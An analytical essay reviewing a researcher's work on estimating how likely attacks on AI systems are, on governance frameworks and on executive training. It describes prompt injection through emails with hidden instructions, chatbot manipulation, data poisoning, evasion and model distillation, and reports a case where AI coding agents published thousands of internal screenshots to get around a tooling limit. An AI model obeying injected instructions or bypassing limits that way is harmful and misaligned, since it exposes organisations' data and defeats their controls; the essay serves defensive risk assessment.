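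The project's public announcements give no estimated rate for any kind of attack, no starting assumptions and no margins of error. Those are the results a company would need for its own risk assessment. Sadhani was still treating the matter as open in a 2026 talk titled *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*

### Why 91 incidents don't give a rate

The number of reported incidents is roughly the number of exposed systems, times the rate of successful attacks, times the share of those attacks that anyone reports. The databases give only the number of reported incidents. If the 91 incidents had come from 10,000 systems in one year, the reported rate would be about 0.9%. With a million systems, it would be about 0.009%. If only one attack in ten reached a database, the actual rate would be ten times higher in either case.

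The same problem affects trends. Twice as many companies using chatbots could produce twice as many incidents without any single chatbot becoming riskier.

Attacks on AI are probably severely under-reported. Farlow notes that victims worry about their reputations and that no rule specifically requires them to report attacks on AI. MIT, which runs an AI incident tracker, warns that voluntary reporting makes sampling bias inevitable. The EU's AI Act does require reports of some incidents, but *Position* (2024), a paper on disclosing AI vulnerabilities, argues that the Act defines them by harm and impact and leaves out how the attack worked. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* finds that the OECD's own reporting framework similarly lacks information that security teams need. A newer EU duty to report began in September 2026, but in *The hardest AI security problems*, Constantin (2026)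 says it is "aimed elsewhere", not at the risks of over-powerful agents.

The incidents that do get reported aren't a representative sample either. A bank has to notice that a model has been poisoned before it can report it, whereas users screenshot a chatbot's ridiculous answer within minutes. So the 91 incidents aren't reliable evidence of which kinds of attack are most common.

Even the total depends on who is counting:

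- Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, assembled 32 AI security incidents.
- May, Krüger and Leich, in *SoK*, counted 240 from 2014 to 2023, but included safety incidents.
- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms of all kinds, held 1,366 by March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).
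- *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset released in June 2026, has 7,725 entries because it includes research findings as well as real events.

### What attackers have actually done

Farlow is more careful in her book than in her talks. In the Black Hat abstract, she describes attackers using adversarial machine learning "in novel ways". In *AI Threats*, she writes that AI-specific weaknesses are mostly still in research or testing, while ordinary software flaws are common in AI products. She finds "limited public evidence" of attackers exploiting the flaws researchers have catalogued, and adds that it's hard to tell whether attackers aren't trying or defenders aren't noticing.

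The evidence for ordinary flaws is strong. For each fortnightly bulletin, Farlow's team finds at least a dozen AI-related entries in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), or more than 300 a year. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 for 2025, up 34.6% on the year before. Nearly half of those with scores were rated high or critical. The researchers work for Trend Micro, a security company with a commercial interest in worrying buyers, but the CVE entries are public. Grosse and colleagues also found that many of the 32 incidents they studied came from ignoring established good practice.

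A catalogued flaw isn't an attack, and Farlow's real-world cases are weaker evidence than they look. In 2023 a Vice journalist used a voice generated with ElevenLabs software to get past Lloyds Bank's Voice ID check. This was an attack on the model, because the system accepted a synthetic voice as a customer's. But the journalist was testing his own account, so the case shows that such a fraud was possible but doesn't count as one.

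In another of her cases, from 2020, poachers got past AI-powered infrared cameras in South Africa's Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park and killed four rhinos. Farlow doesn't explain how they got past the cameras. It was an evasion attack if they disguised themselves so that the model failed to recognise them as people, but not if they walked where the cameras weren't pointing, since that wouldn't have involved the machine learning.

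Her other two examples don't help much. A customer did manipulate a Chevrolet dealership's language-model chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe for $1, but a chatbot's agreement isn't a completed sale. A researcher received unsolicited answers from ChatGPT after sending empty prompts, but Farlow herself calls this only a "suspected" exploit. Of the four cases, only the poaching involved criminals doing clear harm, and the model's role is least certain in that case.

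More recent evidence has the same problem. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists a case from September 2026 in which AI coding agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots on public web pages to get around a tooling limit. This exposed material from over 300 organisations, but no attacker was involved. Another September entry describes a serious flaw in the official Python toolkit for MCP that would let malicious servers steal login credentials, but not an actual theft. Criminals did tamper with three releases of Xinference, a free tool for running AI models, in April 2026, but they used a conventional supply chain attack of the kind they might have used against any popular software.

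The 2026 evidence mostly strengthens Farlow's point about ordinary flaws. It gives a company good reason to update its AI software promptly, but it is much less useful for estimating how often someone will poison the company's training data.

### Copying models

The clearest sign of people exploiting AI models at scale is copying through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

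Farlow uses DeepSeek to discuss how severe and how likely an attack is, but she misidentifies the model that shook US technology shares in 2025 as R2 instead of R1. She also calls the episode a theft before acknowledging that nobody has validated the claim.

Distillation isn't theft in the same way as breaking in and taking a model's weights. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), reports that it is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors. A US official quoted in the report considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Distillation fits Farlow's "disclose" category, but the risk falls mainly on companies that own valuable models, and a hospital that rents a chatbot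 has little to lose from it.

### Other ways to estimate likelihood

*CORTEX* (2025) uses over 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a much larger collection than Farlow's. It groups them by technical weakness and combines likelihood and impact, adjusting for regulation and where the system runs. The larger sample covers more kinds of failure, but many are accidents, which are poor evidence about attackers. The database also doesn't record systems that worked without trouble, so the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate is still missing.

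SaferAI, a French non-profit, relies more on experts. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates how much AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. It covers attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI, but the method could transfer. The researchers chose nine scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts and broke each into quantities that people can estimate separately. They estimated the risk without AI, then how much AI would add. For one scenario, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models produced estimates for more scenarios, and an expert checked those for implausible values.

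This approach doesn't depend on incident counts, which helps when the attacks are new. But the answers rest on judgement, and the experts varied greatly in how confident they were. Breaking the problem into parts at least shows where they disagree. For example, two people who give different odds of a chatbot leaking customer records might agree on how often someone will try to extract them and disagree only on whether the filter works, which the company can test.

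A company can combine these approaches using its own records. It can count in its logs how many requests the chatbot handled and how many looked like attacks, which gives it the denominator that public databases lack. Testers can measure how often such attacks succeed. The resulting estimate will describe the company's own system, but it will miss attacks nobody recognised and go out of date when the model or the attackers change.

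## Governance and advice to boards and executives

A company can rank its threats well and still do nothing about them. Farlow raised this problem with the Australian government in 2023. Farlow and Banfield recommended that the government fund a technical ecosystem for testing, assuring and auditing AI, and use policy and law to mandate how organisations secure their AI systems.

The ecosystem they wanted would consist of more research joining cybersecurity and AI security, outsiders who test models by attacking them, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), and a way for academics to pass discoveries to the industries affected. They wanted a mandate because, they argued, many of the software security efforts led by Microsoft and others wouldn't have lasted if regulation hadn't given less well-resourced organisations a reason to follow. They also wanted the Australian Cyber Security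 Centre, part of the Signals Directorate, to take on AI security standards and reporting.

Australia has since done some of this. The Australian Signals Directorate, with US agencies and other partners, has published guidance on using AI securely. Federal agencies also follow a policy on responsible use of AI. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has appointed an accountable official and trained staff in the fundamentals of AI under that policy, according to its *AI transparency statement* (2026). The Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for agencies, now includes AI guidance, though this "adds little beyond basic risk assessment", according to the website Day One's summary of an episode of the podcast *Secured*. These steps came after the submission, but not necessarily because of it. They are guidance for companies and rules for agencies, and don't create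 a general legal duty to secure AI.

Such a duty might achieve less than Farlow and Banfield hoped. *Securing the Nation*, a University of Canberra and Cisco report by den Hartog, Liu and colleagues, finds that Australian agencies still lag in implementing security frameworks that are already mandatory. Cisco sells security products, but iTnews reports in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* that the national auditor has criticised agencies for similar failings. The request for testers and auditors is therefore at least as important as the request for a law.

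Farlow and Banfield also complained that nobody regulates the red teams at large technology companies, the staff who attack their employer's AI to find weaknesses. They warned that the main purpose of such a team might be good publicity. The US government has since secured some outside checking. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

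These commitments are voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the underlying accord "nonbinding". The companies will hire their own auditors, and monitoring a model's safety doesn't test how well it withstands attackers, so Farlow and Banfield's complaint still mostly applies.

### NIST's four functions and an AI assistant

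Inside a company, two documents often shape this work. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary and has four functions:

- Govern: set the rules, the responsibilities and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Map: work out what the system does, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test and monitor those risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat, act on them and respond when something fails.

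*AI Governance, Compliance & Risk Management* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and that any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can seek voluntary certification against it.

According to Nemko Digital, NIST designed the AI RMF to complement a company's existing risk management. NIST's Cyber AI Profile similarly adds AI to an existing security program. Miranda and Shankar, writing for the RSA Conference, a security industry event, report that New York's financial regulator also expects firms to manage AI risk within their existing cybersecurity frameworks.

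Farlow mentions neither NIST nor ISO in her published interviews about advising organisations, so it is unclear how much she uses either document with clients, and the four functions shouldn't be taken for her own method. In 2023 she and Banfield did cite ISO's unfinished AI standards and a NIST statement on the value of standards as signs of progress. In the ninth chapter of her book, she describes governance as working out how to "incentivize, or even compel" responsible use of AI through policy, standards and risk frameworks.

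Suppose a software supplier adds an AI assistant to an accounting firm's email and document software. The assistant can search files, summarise messages and send replies. To govern it, the firm gives one named manager the power to approve or refuse the assistant, and to switch it off in an emergency. The firm also decides which client information staff may give the assistant.

To map the risks, the manager finds out which files the assistant can read and where the supplier sends the data. A threat model turns up two problems. Years ago somebody shared the payroll folder with the whole firm. Nobody noticed, but the assistant will now find it for anyone who asks about salaries. Strangers can also send the assistant instructions by emailing the firm.

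The firm then measures both problems. One tester logs in as a junior employee and asks the assistant what the partners earn. Another sends 50 emails containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows the instructions in three. The firm can't turn this result into a yearly probability of attack because it doesn't know how often attackers will try, but it now knows it can't rely on the assistant to ignore hidden instructions.

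To manage the risks, the firm blocks the assistant's access to the payroll folder and requires a person to approve every message the assistant drafts. It first gives the assistant to twenty employees, and it repeats the tests when the supplier changes the model. If the software doesn't allow the approval step, the firm leaves the assistant off.

In its guidance for AI customers, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends clear roles, defined chains of approval and a review of AI audit policies at least once a year. A yearly review is frequent enough for the policy, but an AI assistant needs checking more often because its supplier could add a feature next week.

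### Farlow's advice to leaders

Farlow thinks education has to come before controls. In *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, a 2026 interview with Pandagle, she says that large companies adopting AI most often lack "literacy" rather than anything technical. She argues that if executives don't understand the risks and practitioners don't understand how attackers behave, the company ends up with superficial controls because nobody has thought properly about what they are for.

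In her UNSW BusinessThink profile, Farlow urges leaders to "risk-assess every tool", including products they already use whose suppliers add AI features by default. She also advises them to document their systems, be open about where data goes, and define who is responsible for AI security and governance. She says staff need continuing training as their jobs change, and clear rules about what they may put into ChatGPT, with reasons for those rules.

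The accounting firm's case shows why default features deserve attention. The firm didn't buy a new product, so a purchase order would never have triggered a review. But a company with 200 pieces of software can't build a full threat model for each one. It could first ask whether each tool has access to confidential data and whether it can act on something an outsider sends, then closely examine the tools that raise concern. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, similarly leaves organisations to set priorities from their own risk assessments.

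Farlow also warns against leaving security to the vendor. Potential clients often tell her, "Oh, we use Microsoft. Microsoft is responsible for our security", which she says isn't true. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues had reported the same attitude in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), after interviewing developers and security staff at 28 organisations. One respondent who rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against adversarial attacks.

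Buyers are also often vague about what they expect. The *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), was based on interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in any specific security features, 39% said no and 33% weren't sure.

Farlow's warning is right, but it would be more useful if she separated the supplier's responsibilities from the customer's. An accounting firm can't retrain its supplier's model or secure the supplier's data centres, but only the firm can know that its junior staff shouldn't see the payroll folder.

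Farlow tells organisations not to do everything at once. She assesses where a client is on a "maturity spectrum" and adds more sophisticated controls as it progresses. However, what the AI can do is a better guide to how fast to add controls than how mature the organisation is. Gradual adoption is sensible for a small business that uses a chatbot to polish its newsletter, but it could be dangerous for an inexperienced start-up that lets an agent move customers' money, because that company needs strict limits from the first day.

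### Training executives

Farlow wants executive training to use realistic attack scenarios instead of "dull click-through slides". She aims to sharpen leaders' judgement without turning them into engineers. For example, a trainer might tell an accounting firm's board that its AI assistant has just emailed a client's tax file to a stranger. The directors would have to decide whether to switch the assistant off and whom to notify before anyone knew the cause.

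Some evidence suggests that people like learning this way. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, built two capture-the-flag challenges to demonstrate data poisoning. In this format, participants break into a system prepared for the purpose. A survey of students at Carnegie Mellon University found that the format engaged their interest. Executives may respond differently, and interest may not change what people do afterwards.

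Farlow wants to judge training by changed behaviour, not by quizzes. When training works, she says, AI security stops being "someone else's problem" and becomes the board's responsibility. That is a good standard, but a board can discuss AI security every month without making any system safer. More convincing evidence would be how many AI features staff assessed before switching them on, or how quickly they reported a planted suspicious message. The company would need the same figures from before the training, and ideally from a department that hadn't had it yet, because a well-publicised attack on a competitor might otherwise explain the improvement.

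### The Bureau of Statistics contract

The best example of Farlow's advice in practice is a contract Mileva won in 2025 with the Australian Bureau of Statistics. HerCanberra's *How this Canberra female-led firm beat big consulting* reports that Mileva and its partner, Malware Security, were to develop an AI security framework and risk assessment guidance. Farlow told Pandagle that the work also included mandatory training, and called it the first such program in an Australian government department outside national security.

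The government paid only at the end, and Farlow says she sold her house to keep the company running and pay her team. Payment terms like these will make it harder for small firms to join the ecosystem of specialist testers and auditors that she recommended for Australia in 2023.

Neither the framework nor an evaluation of the training appears to be public. In July 2026 the Bureau stated that all staff who use AI must complete AI training and agree to follow its directives on acceptable use. The previous year's statement, preserved by a tracker in ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Bureau of Statistics*, mentioned training in AI fundamentals but no such requirement. The timing fits Mileva's contract, so its work may have contributed to the change, but the Bureau doesn't mention Mileva or say that the required training covers attacks on AI. Requiring staff to attend also doesn't show that their behaviour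 has changed, which is the result Farlow wants.

The Bureau also described sensible precautions for its 2026 census chatbot. The chatbot works from a pre-written knowledge base, doesn't learn from what users type, and automatically removes personal details, so a member of the public would struggle to poison it through conversation. It isn't clear whether Mileva had any part in these precautions.

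Cyber Daily's *Be counted* (2026) reports that the national auditor examined the Bureau's cybersecurity before the census and that the Bureau accepted all the auditor's recommendations. The audit assessed readiness for the census and did not test Mileva's framework.

### Tracing the 90% and 14% figures

Farlow often starts her case for urgency with figures on how many businesses use AI and how few consider its security. In the 2023 submission, she and Banfield write that over 90% of business leaders surveyed use some kind of AI, but that "just a fraction" of those businesses consider AI security or know about it. The MINT page on her likelihood project repeats the 90% figure and gives the fraction as 14%, without citing a source.

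The submission cites Siva Kumar and colleagues for both claims, but their study contains neither figure. It couldn't have produced an adoption rate, because the researchers deliberately chose organisations with relatively mature investments in machine learning. They did find that few were prepared, but their results don't match the submission's 14%. Three of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer (12%) said they secured their machine-learning systems, and five of 28 (about 18%) had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

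In her book, Farlow attributes the 90% to a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG. She adds that only 5% of executives reported a mature AI governance program and that 27% saw no need for one. The last two figures match KPMG's (2023) March survey of 225 US executives, although the 27% also includes companies that said they hadn't reached enough scale. The 90% isn't in KPMG's account of that survey, and 60% of the executives said they were still a year or two away from their first generative AI system. In KPMG's June 2023 survey, 93% of business leaders expected generative AI to provide value, but only 35% had deployed it. Farlow may have confused expecting value with using AI, or taken the number from another source.

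Better figures show much lower adoption across all businesses. In the UK's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of those had security measures to manage the risks, and a third had no plans for any, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. DSIT's earlier survey found that 40% of businesses using AI had specific security practices for it and 47% had none, though its sample wasn't representative. So Farlow is right that most businesses neglect AI security, but she shouldn't keep using the 90% and 14% figures unless she can source them.

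### Is literacy the main gap?

Farlow says training should come first, but she sells that training, so her claim needs support from people who don't sell it. Some of the evidence does support her. In DSIT's survey, 29% of the businesses that had or planned AI security practices couldn't say what those practices were, and only 2% mentioned staff training.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning was not significantly linked to concern. This fits Farlow's view that technical people need security education too, but a sample of 12 can easily miss a real link or exaggerate one. People who are more concerned also may not do more to secure their systems.

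Other evidence points to different obstacles. DSIT asked businesses that had no AI security practices, and no plans for them, why they didn't. Only 14% said they hadn't considered the matter or didn't know enough. Another 14% said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive, 11% that they didn't use it widely enough, and 10% that their general security already covered it. Some of these businesses may have made a reasonable decision, but others may be wrong about their own systems, which would still be a literacy problem.

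More executives seem to be aware of AI security risk than confident about handling it. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey described in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, 70% of executives said they were aware of AI's security implications, but 73% were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy. Executives can be aware of a risk without understanding it, so Farlow could still be right about literacy. Tenable, a security company, also calls respondents' priorities misplaced because 52% named data exposure as their top concern and only 10% named data poisoning. That ranking looks sensible for a company that rents its model.

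Even a well-educated board may not know what to do next. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) describe a large gap between principles and practice. Their research centre at Georgetown University had earlier condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258. They blame the gap on overlapping and sometimes conflicting advice, inaccessible language and a lack of detail about implementation. They recommend that organisations adapt their existing processes for managing software wherever possible.

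Farlow and Banfield gave another explanation when they called for regulation in 2023, arguing that organisations needed incentives. The governance chapter of Farlow's book starts from a similar point, that good tools achieve nothing if organisations don't use them. An executive can understand prompt injection and still decide that fixing it isn't worth delaying a product launch. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that all 28 organisations they studied considered AI security important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

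The Australian government's priorities in 2026 also differ from Farlow's. In an advisory that agencies must follow, the Department of Home Affairs warned that advanced AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation from days to hours. iTnews reports that the department told agencies to fix basic security weaknesses through the Essential Eight, a set of measures from the Australian Signals Directorate that includes prompt patching, and said that agencies can stay protected without using the most advanced AI models.

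The advisory doesn't contradict Farlow, because it concerns attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI. But organisations have to handle both problems with the same staff and money, and many still struggle with the basics. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the share of small businesses that had carried out a cybersecurity risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year. Australian agencies still lag despite being told repeatedly what to do, which suggests that knowing what to do isn't enough.

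Basic security measures also prevent some attacks on AI. Patching AI software promptly fixes ordinary flaws, and strict file permissions keep the accounting firm's assistant out of the payroll folder. Neither would stop the assistant from obeying a hidden instruction in an email. To prevent that, someone at the firm has to understand that the attack is possible, so Farlow's emphasis on education makes sense here. But the firm shouldn't wait for a training course before restricting access to the folder.
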